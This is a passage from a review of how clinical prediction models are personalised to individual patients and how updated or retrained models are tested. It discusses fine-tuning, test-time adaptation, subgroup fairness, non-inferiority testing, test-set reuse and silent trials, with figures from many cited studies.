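Fine-tuning mainly helped people for whom the general network had been less than 80% accurate. Experts agree on only about 83% of sleep stages, so there was little room for improvement above that. A network trained only on the person's first night did significantly worse than the general one. This fits the variance example, in which a patient's limited data are most useful when combined with other people's.

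Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting*, fine-tuned six types of neural network for 200 people with wearable devices and smartphones. The networks predicted daily steps, screen time and sleep up to eight days ahead, and the devices provided the labels. Each person had about 84 days of data.

The researchers report that fine-tuning reduced errors by 16–60%, but their detailed results for forecasts eight days ahead show smaller gains. Errors fell by 35–51% for sleep and by 3–19% for screen time. For steps, the change in error ranged from a 19% reduction to a 7% increase, depending on the type of network. These figures are averages, and the researchers do not report how many of the 200 people got worse forecasts.

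Fine-tuning reduced the error for sleep from 34–47 minutes to 21–28 minutes, but the population models were a weak baseline. Five of the six were less accurate than repeating the last recorded night, which had an error of 35 minutes. The study doesn't describe how it separated the days used to fine-tune each person's model from the days used to test it. If these days overlapped, some of the improvement would come from the networks memorizing the test data.

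Fine-tuning clearly reduced accuracy when data were scarce. In a second dataset, with about 22 hourly observations per person, it increased errors by up to 40% for the longer forecasts. Nicolaou and colleagues recommend at least one or two weeks of personal data.

A few minutes can be enough to improve accuracy for other signals. In *Transformer-Based Trajectory Prescription for sEMG-Optimizing Robot-Mediated Rehabilitation*, Parra, Khoshnami and colleagues (2026) built a model that chooses exercises on a rehabilitation robot to produce a desired pattern of muscle activity. They trained it on ten healthy people and fine-tuned it for six others. Each new task required up to a minute of recording and about 35 seconds of training. Errors fell for all six people, by roughly 2–12%. Such robots are intended for stroke patients, who may move less predictably.

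In radiotherapy, *Multi-Patient Vision Transformer for Markerless Tumor Motion Forecasting* reports that a shared model's errors in predicting a tumour's movement fell steadily as researchers fine-tuned it on more labelled images from the patient.

### Wrong labels and later changes

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the patient's labels, including their errors. More data tends to average out random errors, but not errors that are always in the same direction. In the variance example, suppose every measurement from a patient is 1.5 units too high. The expected squared error of using those measurements alone cannot fall below 1.5² = 2.25, however many there are, compared with 1 for the population average.

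This kind of failure can be hard to notice. If a glucose sensor always reads too low, a model fine-tuned on its readings will learn to forecast glucose levels that are too low. Those forecasts will look accurate when the developer tests them against the same sensor, but an independent blood test would reveal the error.

*Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations* (2026), a study of pregnant women and newborns, reports that deliberately introducing moderate label errors slightly reduced the AUROC of a fine-tuned model, which still outperformed the original. But that model was adapted to a population, so correct labels from other people could outweigh the wrong ones, whereas a seizure model that learns from one labelled event has no other labels to offset a mistake.

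Even a well-fitted personal model can become outdated as the patient changes. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) followed people over several sessions in which they imagined movements while a computer interpreted their brain signals. Fine-tuning on the last three or four sessions worked about as well as fine-tuning on all earlier ones, and sometimes slightly better. The researchers suggest that people were learning to control the system, which made their older recordings less relevant. Developers therefore have to choose how much of a patient's past data to use, much as a hospital chooses how many years of records to use for a population model.

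*On the redundancy of denoising in electrocardiogram reconstruction* cites two studies of models that reconstruct electrocardiograms. In those studies, fine-tuning for individual patients improved the correlation with the true signal by up to 0.02, and the benefit lasted for up to two years.

### Can it undo the damage from retraining?

Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy that fine-tuning would have to reverse. In *AttenGluco*, Farahmand, Rahimi Azghan and colleagues (2025) trained a glucose model on one group after another, including healthy people, people with prediabetes and people with type 2 diabetes, and found that training on new groups increased its errors for earlier ones. *GluMind* (2025) measures the same effect with a forgetting ratio, which compares a model's performance on a group when it first learned that group with its performance on the same group after later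 training. But Cinar and colleagues got their gains by fine-tuning models that had not been retrained in this way, so the two sets of results can't reliably predict how much accuracy patients would recover.

The closest evidence comes from the sleep study. Mikkelsen and de Vos included each person's first night in the general network's training data, then fine-tuned the network on the same night. Fine-tuning therefore added no new information and only gave that person's data more weight. Accuracy still improved, which suggests that a shared model can underuse an individual's data even after training on it, and that fine-tuning can correct this.

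The researchers also trained hundreds of versions of the general network, each without the second nights of one to ten people. When they left out certain people together, the network was less accurate for those people and fine-tuning helped them more. They think these people shared unusual sleep signals, which had become rarer in the training data. Something similar could happen when newer patients come to outnumber earlier ones. But the researchers trained these networks from scratch rather than retraining an existing one on newer patients, so the results suggest that fine-tuning would restore some of the lost accuracy but don't show how much.

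Recovery also depends on what the retraining changed. A personal offset can correct forecasts that have become too high for a patient, but it cannot restore the model's ability to detect the pattern that precedes that patient's seizures. Retraining the last layer may not restore it either if the earlier layers no longer extract the relevant features. Retraining every layer could, but it requires more data and is riskier, as the muscle-signal study showed.

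Each patient also needs a separate copy of the model. *Affect and Effect* (2026) trained a single network to recognise emotions from the EEG recordings of one person after another. The network became accurate for the latest person but lost accuracy on the earlier ones. If a device maker fine-tuned one shared model for each patient in turn, the model would again become inaccurate for the earlier patients.

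If each patient has a separate copy of the model, a simpler solution for those still in care is to leave them on the old model if it works well for them and give the retrained one to others. Patients who stay on the old model lose no accuracy through retraining, but they also miss any improvements, and the maker has to support several versions. If a patient later switches, the maker will usually have to repeat the fine-tuning, because a last layer fitted to the old network's features may not work with the new network's. Neither fine-tuning nor keeping the old model helps a new patient who resembles the earlier cohort but has no labelled data yet.

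## Can a model be personalised for a patient who has no outcome history?

Fine-tuning on a patient's own labels requires examples of the outcome, and many patients have none. A patient admitted with healthy kidneys has only hours labelled "no kidney injury". A newborn has no earlier recordings, yet clinicians want useful information from brain monitoring within hours of birth, as Temko, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) note in *Toward a Personalized Real-Time Diagnosis in Neonatal Seizure Detection*.

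Fine-tuning a model on a patient's record without events would push its predictions for that patient towards zero risk. When the event did not happen, the usual loss for a predicted risk p is −ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0. Every step of training therefore lowers the predicted risk, whatever the patient's measurements were.

For a patient with no outcome history, developers can borrow outcomes from similar patients, adjust the model to the patient's unlabelled signal, or use characteristics such as age and sex. Each of these methods has improved average accuracy in at least one study. None of the main studies measured whether the improvement lasts when a newer cohort replaces the one used to build the model.

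### Borrowing outcomes from similar patients

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning*, predicted acute kidney injury a day ahead. They used 76,957 admissions to the University of Kansas hospital between 2007 and 2016, of which 9.4% involved kidney injury. For each new patient, their method builds a separate logistic regression:

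1. Calculate the distance between the new patient and every stored patient, using 1,892 variables. Each variable has a weight, so some differences count more than others.
2. Select the nearest patients. The main analysis used the nearest 10% of the training records, or about 6,200 admissions.
3. Start with the population model's coefficients.
4. Continue training on the selected patients, whose outcomes are known.

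The weights in the first step come from earlier training, which repeatedly adjusts them based on how well the resulting personal models predict.

Starting from the population model matters because 6,200 admissions are few for estimating 1,892 coefficients. When Liu and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a random 5% of the records, its AUROC was 0.10 lower than that of the population model trained on all of them. Starting from the full model's coefficients reduced the difference to 0.03. But models trained on random samples never matched the full population model, so the method's advantage came mainly from choosing similar patients.

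The similar-patient method had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the population model. The researchers also examined the 20 diagnosis groups with the highest rates of kidney injury. The similar-patient method had a higher AUROC in all 20, by 0.06 on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The table shows results for some other groups, which the researchers chose from earlier research. The separate models also started from the population model's coefficients.

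| Patients | Admissions | Kidney injuries | AUROC, population model | AUROC, separate model for the group | AUROC, similar patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant | 240 | 121 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cardiac surgery | 1,803 | 466 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis | 2,306 | 349 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Over 65 | 16,609 | 1,759 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Knee replacement | 1,398 | 57 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
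| Taking cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug | 222 | 21 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The similar-patient method helped most when a group differed sharply from other patients. In cardiac surgery, for example, the coefficient for age was nearly twice its average across diagnosis groups. A hospital could get much of this benefit more simply by training a separate model for each diagnosis. Across the 20 high-risk groups combined, the AUROC was 0.75 for the population model, 0.78 for separate models and 0.79 for the similar-patient method. For patients taking cisplatin, the similar-patient method had a lower AUROC than the population model, but 21 injuries are too few to establish that it made their predictions worse.

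These results come from one hospital and from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. This mixes admissions from different years, so the method could match a patient from 2009 with patients from 2016, and the study doesn't show how accurate it would be for later cohorts. Some patients also had several admissions, so the search could have matched one of a patient's admissions with another admission of the same patient. The researchers made each prediction a day before the injury began, but a hospital can't identify that time in advance.

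Replacing the stored patients with a newer cohort could remove the patients the method needs. Suppose a hospital stores 60,000 admissions and the method selects the 10% nearest to a new patient. If 6,000 admissions closely resemble that patient, all those selected are good matches. If a newer cohort of the same size contains only 600 such admissions, the method still selects 6,000, and nine in ten are poor matches. The starting coefficients also come from the newer cohort, so the patient's model will be close to the retrained population model, which may no longer predict well for similar patients.

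Keeping the earlier records would prevent this. It should also affect newer patients less than replay does in a shared model, because each regression uses only the nearest records. But the earlier outcomes may reflect outdated care, and a change in diagnosis codes could make two similar patients appear dissimilar.

Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes that models show clinicians the group of similar patients behind each prediction, along with those patients' outcomes. Clinicians could then notice when the matches were few or unsuitable. Zheng also lists hypotheses that other researchers could test.

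### Using a recording before anyone has labelled it

A brain recording shows how a patient's signal differs from other people's, even if nobody has marked the seizures in it. *Cross-Patient Seizure Onset Zone Classification by Patient-Dependent Weight* (Zhao, Sugano and Tanaka, 2025) uses this information to decide which training patients should count most. Its network uses recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface to identify the area where seizures begin, which surgeons may then remove.

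The researchers first trained the network on ten patients. They then passed the eleventh patient's unlabelled signal through it and compared the resulting features with those of each training patient. They continued training on the ten patients' labelled data, multiplying each patient's loss by a weight based on that patient's similarity to the eleventh. They repeated this with each of the 11 patients as the new patient.

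Average accuracy rose from 66% to 76% or 77%, depending on how they measured similarity, and it rose for all 11 patients. But one patient's accuracy was still only 45–46%, when guessing would give 50%. The gain is also uncertain for several reasons:

- The comparison did not include a network that received the extra training with equal weights.
- The published formula sets each weight equal to a measure that is normally larger for less similar data, although the text describes the opposite.
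- Three of the improved accuracies are exactly 66.67%. On balanced data like these, that is the F1 score of a model that puts every sample in the onset zone, and such a model's accuracy is only 50%. Correcting all three to 50% would still leave averages of about 73% and 75%.

### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is processing a new patient's unlabelled signal. A common method, Tent, adjusts some of a network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. If p is the predicted probability that a segment contains a seizure, Tent reduces the entropy:

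H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy H of a predicted probability p is highest when p is 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. If z is the log-odds of p, the slope of H with respect to z is −z × p(1 − p). Reducing H therefore pushes positive log-odds up and negative log-odds down. A segment's predicted probability moves from 60% towards 100%, or from 40% towards 0%, whether or not the prediction is correct.

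Adaptation can help if the network already classifies most of the patient's segments correctly, because the adjustments that make it more confident about those segments may also correct some uncertain ones. But if the network mistakes a recurring pattern, such as electrical noise from chewing, for a seizure, adaptation can make it more confident in that mistake.

Omnicuris, a medical education site, describes a 2026 study led by H. Feng, *Enhancing Cross-Patient Seizure Detection with Test-Time Adaptation*. The study added blocks to ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. These blocks update their parameters as the network processes a new patient's recording. The study also used a consistency loss, which in such methods usually penalises a network for giving different answers to slightly altered copies of the same signal. This loss needs no labels, but a network can satisfy it by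 giving the same wrong answer for every copy.

The network's accuracy was 95.2% on the public CHB-MIT dataset and 91.9% on a public dataset from Siena. Measuring how much adaptation contributed would also require the accuracy of the same network without adaptation.

A broader comparison, *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested three methods on existing large networks trained on many people's brain recordings. The methods were Tent; SHOT, which, unlike Tent, also encourages a network to use every category about equally often; and T3A, which leaves the network's parameters unchanged. For each category, T3A averages the features of segments that the network has classified confidently, then compares new segments with those averages.

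The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, when the networks classified sleep stages from in-ear sensors. The networks' original training data included no ear recordings.

| Network | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | −6.4 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| REVE-Base | −3.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| REVE-Large | −1.8 | −6.8 | +2.2 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

T3A's largest gain was 18.9 points, for REVE-Base on the CHB-MIT seizure data. But all three methods reduced performance at separating normal recordings from abnormal ones. SHOT also pushes predictions towards equal-sized categories, which seems poorly suited to seizures because they are rare in long recordings. Lee and colleagues adapted each network to a stream of recordings from all the test patients, so adapting separately to each person might work better or worse. They did not test calibration or changes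 over time.

There is less evidence about new patients for models that forecast seizures before they start. Shafiezadeh et al. (2024) found that only 21 articles, or 4% of the published work, tested models on people absent from the training data. *CLSP-REQA* cites one study in which domain adaptation raised the AUROC for unseen patients from 0.69 to 0.75. Domain adaptation reduces the differences between the features a network extracts from different groups of patients.

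### How a model can reinforce its own errors

Temko and colleagues tried to limit this problem in newborns by using two models. A fixed model, trained on other babies, estimates the probability that each segment of the new baby's recording is a seizure. A second model adapts to those estimates, giving more weight to the confident ones, and the system combines both models' predictions. The second model's mistakes cannot affect later labels, because those come only from the fixed model, but the second model still learns from the fixed model's mistakes.

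The second model stores typical feature values for seizures and for normal activity. In simplified form, it updates the seizure values like this:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × average of segments labelled as seizures

Suppose a feature averages 10 during other babies' seizures. In the new baby it averages 14 during seizures and 4 the rest of the time, and α is 0.6. If 80% of the segments labelled as seizures really are seizures, their average is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12, and the stored value moves from 10 to 10.8, closer to the baby's true 14. If only 50% are real seizures, their average is 9 and the stored value falls to 9.6. In this example, adaptation helps only when more than 60% of the seizure labels are right.

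The test covered 18 newborns who had 1,389 seizures in total. With false alarms held at one every five hours, adaptation raised the average share of seizures detected from 63% to 70%. Accuracy in the range where false alarms are rare improved significantly for eight babies and worsened significantly for two. A few minutes of expert labels worked better than hours of automatic ones, giving the second type of model an AUROC of 0.975 rather than 0.969.

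Even error-free adaptation to a patient's unlabelled signal cannot show how that patient's inputs relate to the outcome, P(y given x), because the signal contains information only about the distribution of the inputs, P(x). If a pattern that is harmless in most people precedes seizures in one patient, the model cannot learn this from the signal alone.

Retraining on a newer cohort could make adaptation more dangerous for patients who resemble the earlier one. Suppose 80% of the old fixed model's seizure labels for such a baby were right, but only 50% of the retrained model's labels are. In the example above, adaptation would then move the stored value away from the baby's true value, adding to the damage from forgetting. Zhao and colleagues' method does not learn from its own labels, but it needs suitable training patients. If the newer cohort has none, the method can only select poor matches.

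### When age, sex or race makes predictions worse

Age and sex are known for almost every patient, but adding such attributes to a model can make its predictions worse for some groups. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows this, although developers often add the attributes believing that they can only improve a model. The table gives the share of people in the training data whom a logistic regression for sleep apnoea misclassified.

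| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30–60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30–60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The two increases amount to about one man and three women, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But on held-out patients, adding age and sex raised the overall error by one percentage point, while training a separate model for each group lowered it by seven points.

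Adding age and sex to a model can make its predictions worse for some patients. One cause is that a simple model adds the effect of age to the effect of sex and cannot represent combinations. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an artificial example in which 25 young men and 25 old women have a condition, while 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A model without age and sex predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. The best simple model with both attributes predicts that everyone except the old men has it. It makes only 24 errors, but they are all for young women, whom the first model always classified correctly.

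The researchers propose a "fair use" test with two conditions for every group:

- The model with the attributes should be at least as accurate for the group as a model trained without them.
- The group should not get more accurate predictions by reporting another group's attributes.

A developer can check both by training one additional model. In four of six clinical datasets, the standard kind of logistic regression had a statistically significant violation in its error rate for at least one group. The significance level was a lenient 10%, so some of these violations could be due to chance.

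Suriyakumar and colleagues also examined a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury who needed continuous dialysis. Adding sex and race reduced the overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. For Black women, the model was wrong more often than right, and a separate model reduced their error by more than 30 points. The researchers suggest giving each group whichever model predicts best for it. A developer would have to choose those models using different patients from those used to report the result.

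A model that passes the test on one cohort may fail it on the next. In an example adapted from theirs, a group has 5 ill and 25 healthy people in the training data. A general model classifies all of them as ill and makes 25 errors, while a model that uses the group's attribute classifies them all as healthy and makes 5. If the group later has 30 ill and 25 healthy people, the general model still makes 25 errors, but the model that uses the attribute makes 30. Retraining would correct this for the newer patients, but the retrained model could then misclassify patients at a hospital where they still resemble the earlier ones. Similarly, knowing patients' sex was not enough to make the Michigan data useful for female veterans.

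A developer who repeats the test after retraining also needs to compare the new model with the old one. Suppose that retraining raises a group's error from 20% to 30% without its attributes and from 18% to 27% with them. Supplying the attributes now reduces error by three percentage points instead of two, so the group still passes the first condition, but even with them the new model makes 50% more errors for the group than the old one did.

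## What should be tested before an updated or personalised model is used?

Before replacing a model, a hospital needs evidence that the new version is better for its patients and that no patient group will lose more accuracy than the hospital is willing to accept. A higher score during development is weak evidence of either. Developers usually try many versions and keep the one that scores best on their validation data, so its score is partly due to luck.

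Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often such gains disappear. The study simulated a developer who accepted every update that improved the validation score, then tested the accepted updates on separate data. In 12 clinical prediction tasks, a fifth of the accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced. Small gains were the least reliable. Across five collections of clinical and other data, 38–64% of updates that gained half a percentage point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points.

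Before release, the developer tests the update on patients whose records were not used to build or choose it. The developer freezes the update before the test so that nobody can adjust it in response to the results.

### Running both models on the same patients

The test needs at least two sets of records. The first is from the earlier cohort, and the developer sets it aside before training the original model and never uses it for replay. The original model would have an unfair advantage on records it had trained on, which would exaggerate how much the update had forgotten. Training the update on them would hide some of the forgetting. The second set contains patients who arrived after the last ones used to train the update.

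The old and new models should each be run on both the old and new test sets. When a developer replaces the model and the test data at the same time, a change in the result could come from either, as Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explain in *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026). The invented example below shows the problem for a kidney injury alert. Each test set has 30,000 admissions, of which 1,000 involve kidney injury.

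| Measure | Earlier set, old model | Earlier set, updated model | Later set, old model | Later set, updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Injuries predicted | 1,000 | 850 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Alerts | 6,800 | 5,900 | 8,400 | 7,400 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 75% | 78% | 82% |
| Newly missed patients | – | 70 | – | 40 |
| Newly caught patients | – | 20 | – | 80 |

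The old model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.84 on newer patients, and the update brought it back to 0.88. A developer who compared only the old model's original AUROC with the updated model's latest one would miss both changes. Burgon and colleagues call the drop "potential" and the improvement on current data "learning".

Their third measure, "retention", is the updated model's average accuracy on the test sets from earlier versions, with older sets counting for less. A retention of 0.87 could be a loss or a gain, depending on how the old model did on the same patients. With the weights that Burgon and colleagues used, the original cohort counts for only about 10% of the average after four updates. The model's AUROC on that cohort could fall by 0.10 and lower retention by just 0.01, so a hospital that still treats such patients should look at their results separately.

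The other rows of the table help explain what went wrong. On the earlier set, the AUROC hardly fell, but the updated model predicts 15% too few injuries and sends fewer alerts. Part of the lost sensitivity is therefore a threshold problem, which recalibration for those patients could correct. The updated model detects a net 50 fewer injuries, but it misses 70 patients whom the old model caught. Clinicians can review those 70 records for something the patients have in common, which neither the AUROC nor rank-based compatibility would reveal.

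The developer should name the subgroups before seeing any results, because a search through dozens of groups will find some that look better or worse by chance. Age, sex and race are obvious choices. The evidence in earlier sections also suggests testing patients who lack the update's new inputs, such as laboratory results. It suggests testing recent patients who resemble the earlier cohort as well, since the sealed records may reflect outdated care.

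### How many patients the test needs

For sensitivity, the number that matters is how many patients had the event. If a model catches a share p of n such patients, the 95% confidence interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100 events and a sensitivity of 80%, this gives an interval of ±8 percentage points, so a true loss of 5 points can easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 events, the interval is about ±2.5 points. At ESTOP-AKI's hospital in Chicago, where 3.4% of admissions involved stage 2 kidney injury, collecting 1,000 events would take about 29,000 admissions. At NorthShore, where the rate was 1.4%, it would take about 71,000.

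Comparing two models is harder still if each is tested on different patients, because both results contain chance error. With 100 events each and sensitivities of 80% and 75%, the interval for the difference is about ±12 points. Testing both models on the same patients reduces it. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give the reason:

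variance of difference = variance of new + variance of old − 2 × covariance

The covariance is large when the models tend to catch and miss the same patients. A patient whom both models catch, or both miss, adds nothing to the difference, so only the patients on whom they disagree matter. If m is the share of patients with the event whom the update newly misses and c is the share it newly catches, the change in sensitivity is c − m and its interval is:

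(c − m) ± 1.96 × √((m + c − (m − c)²) ÷ n)

In the example, m is 7% and c is 2%. With 100 events, the interval would be ±5.8 points, half the width of the unpaired one. An unpaired comparison would need four times as many patients to match it. With the 1,000 events in the table, the interval is ±1.8 points, so the loss on the earlier set is between 3.2 and 6.8 points.

Subgroups have the same problem, with fewer events. For a group with 50 of the 1,000 events, the interval for each model's sensitivity is ±11 points. The test often cannot show whether the update harms such a group, and the developer should report this instead of "no significant difference".

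### Deciding how much loss to tolerate

A test can never prove that an update causes no loss of performance, so someone has to decide how large a loss would be acceptable, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. This is a clinical judgement about the harm caused by missed patients and false alarms. The margin should be recorded before the test, because a developer who already knows the result can choose a margin that the update meets.

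An update passes a non-inferiority test if the data rule out a loss larger than the tolerated margin. A different rule is to release the update if the test finds no significant harm. Zhang and colleagues compare the two rules for an update that lowers a score by 0.20, measured with a standard error of 0.10, when the margin is 0.05. The "no detected harm" rule would release this update 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time. A small, noisy test makes release easier under the "no detected harm" rule but harder under the non-inferiority rule.

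They also simulated an update that harmed one of 32 subgroups. The "no detected harm" rule released this update in 99.7% of trials, a rule requiring only that the measured loss be within the margin released it in 41%, and the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The true loss was only a tenth larger than the margin, and a much larger loss would be easier for any rule to detect.

The usual correction for multiple tests is unnecessary when an update must pass in every subgroup. A harmful update can be released only if it passes in the subgroup it harms, and each test limits the chance of that to 5%. However, requiring every subgroup to pass also makes good updates fail more often. Suppose two equally sensitive models disagree on 9% of patients with the event, and the margin is 3 percentage points. About 620 events would then give an 80% chance of passing in one subgroup. With ten independent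 subgroups of that size, the chance of passing in all ten is 11%. Halving the margin would require four times as many events.

Zhang and colleagues had this difficulty in their tests on images of handwritten digits, where the procedure kept the old model every time because there were too few examples to rule out harm. They treat the old model as the safe choice, but it is safe only when harm is measured relative to that model. If it has drifted badly, keeping it may harm more patients than the update would. A hospital in that position could also test a recalibrated version of the old model.

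When there are too few labelled records for a separate test set, developers can use the same records both to choose an update and to test it. Sunaryono's method splits the records into three parts, chooses an update using two parts and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if the gain is probably larger than half a percentage point. In the clinical tasks, none of the accepted updates was a false improvement, but the method rejected about a fifth of the worthwhile updates that the simpler rule would have accepted. Setting aside part of the data for testing also eliminated false improvements, but it accepted fewer updates. Both approaches measure average performance, so developers need further tests to protect earlier patients and subgroups.

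### Why a sealed test set wears out

A sealed test set gives a fair result the first time it is used. If an update fails and the developer revises it and tests again, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad update, ten independent tests of bad updates have about a 40% chance of approving at least one. The developer also keeps changes that raised the score and drops those that lowered it. Some of the changes kept will improve predictions only for the patients in the test set, so the set gradually starts to act as training data even though no model is trained on it directly.

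In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated an extreme case in which the original model was already the best possible and a developer tested 50 modifications on the same 100 observations, deliberately building on whatever passed. The usual test approved at least one inferior model in 75% of simulations. By the end, the test indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but the true AUROC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

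They recommend telling the developer only whether an update passed, because a detailed score reveals more about the test patients. They also make the standard for passing stricter to allow for repeated tests. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate among all possible tests, but it rejects many good updates. Methods that recover some of the permitted error rate after each approval, and account for the similarity between successive versions, reject fewer. In a simulation with 800 observations and 15 rounds of testing, the simplest correction approved two updates on average and the best alternative approved 5.5.

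A hospital can refresh its later test set with each new year's patients, but the earlier set is harder to replace because no more patients will arrive from that period. A developer could divide the earlier set into parts and use one for each major release. However, splitting 1,000 events five ways leaves 200 per test, which widens the interval for sensitivity from ±2.5 to ±5.5 percentage points.

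### Small losses that add up

Accuracy can decline over a series of updates even if each one passes a fair test. If the test allows each version to be up to 2 points less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall by nearly 10 points over five updates. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated repeated updates to a model in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. To be approved, an update had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. When the policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates, and sensitivity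 and specificity both fell from 79% to 72%. When the policy required each proposal to be acceptable against every version approved so far, both measures stayed at about 78%.

Comparing every update only with the original model is also inadequate. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. A policy that compared them only with the original approved more than two-fifths of them, including many that were worse than versions it had already approved. Its final model had a sensitivity of 75%, compared with 80% under the stricter policy.

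These guarantees depend on a stable population. When the researchers made the better of two models change over time, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original model without updates had 77%. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that such error rates hold only if the data keep the same distribution. Drift is a common reason for updating a clinical model, and a hospital cannot rely on the guarantees when it occurs.

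### Silent trials and the way back

An update that passes on stored records can still fail on live data. In a silent trial, the frozen update runs on current patients while clinicians still see only the old model's output. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an obstruction is the cause of hydronephrosis (swelling of the kidney) in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was 0.85–0.91 in two separate silent datasets.

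Silent trials are good at finding failures of that size, but they take much longer to find small losses in performance. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year and Chicago's rate of kidney injury would record 100 events in about two months and 1,000 in about 18 months.

Testing an update silently while the old model is live also biases the results. Suppose the old model flags 70 patients who would otherwise be injured, the update misses them all, and staff who respond to the old model's alerts prevent half of the injuries. The records will then show only 35 newly missed patients. The other 35 will look like the old model's false alarms, which the update correctly avoided, but patients like them will get no alert once the update replaces the old model. The alert log described earlier can help identify these patients.

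Testing practice varies widely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terms and reporting in silent trials and no formal guidance. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international group called Project CANAIRI is developing guidance. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe the group in *Artificial intelligence in context*.

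A silent trial also cannot show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the model's output. Showing benefit requires a trial in which staff use the updated model. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reducing the cost of such a trial by reusing data from a trial of the old model. Both trials must have comparable patients, measure shared inputs in the same way, and involve clinicians who respond in the same way to a given recommendation. If drift prompted the update, the patients may not be comparable.

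After release, the hospital should be able to restore the old version quickly. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023) describes two tools that help: a registry that stores every version of a model, and containers that package each version with the software it needs. The hospital also has to keep the old version's alert threshold and continue supplying its inputs, because the stored model can't be used if installing the update removed a data feed it depends on.

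### Testing a model fitted to one patient

A personalised model should be tested on data from the same patient, recorded after the data used to train it. For a glucose model, a developer might train on a person's first three weeks of readings, use the fourth to decide when to stop training, and test on the fifth. Assigning readings at random would put some taken five minutes apart in different sets, and the model could score well by reproducing the neighbouring value. The periods should also be separated by a gap at least as long as the forecast, because the last training label for a two-hour forecast is a reading from two hours later, which would otherwise fall in the next period.

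The fine-tuned model should be compared with the unmodified population model over the same future period. Otherwise, a week in which the patient is easy to predict could look like a benefit of fine-tuning. It is also useful to test the population model with a simple personal offset, which may provide most of the gain with less risk. If the maker has retrained the population model, the test should also include the patient's current personal model, since the new one would replace it.

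Developers should report results for each patient as well as the average. In the glucose study by Cinar and colleagues, the average score for warnings 5–15 minutes ahead improved after fine-tuning, but five of 12 people had lower scores. Even if fine-tuning had no real effect, however, about half of patients would appear to get worse by chance. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a drop in a patient's score is acceptable, then report how many patients exceed that limit and by how much.

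When events are rare, one patient's data will seldom be enough to show whether a fine-tuned model is reliable for that patient. If someone has five seizures during the test period, missing one more lowers the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points. A developer can instead test the fine-tuning procedure on many patients, and keep each new patient on the unmodified model until they have as much data as the procedure needed to work reliably in those tests.

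Updating a model with too little data can make it less accurate. In the fetal ultrasound study described earlier, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, which adapted a model to a new device rather than to a patient, fine-tuning on two images raised the average error against manual tracings from 9.5 to 11.8 mm. The share of measurements wrong by more than 40 mm rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. Results also depended heavily on which two images the researchers drew. Across five draws, the measurements for the same fetus spanned almost 20 mm on average.

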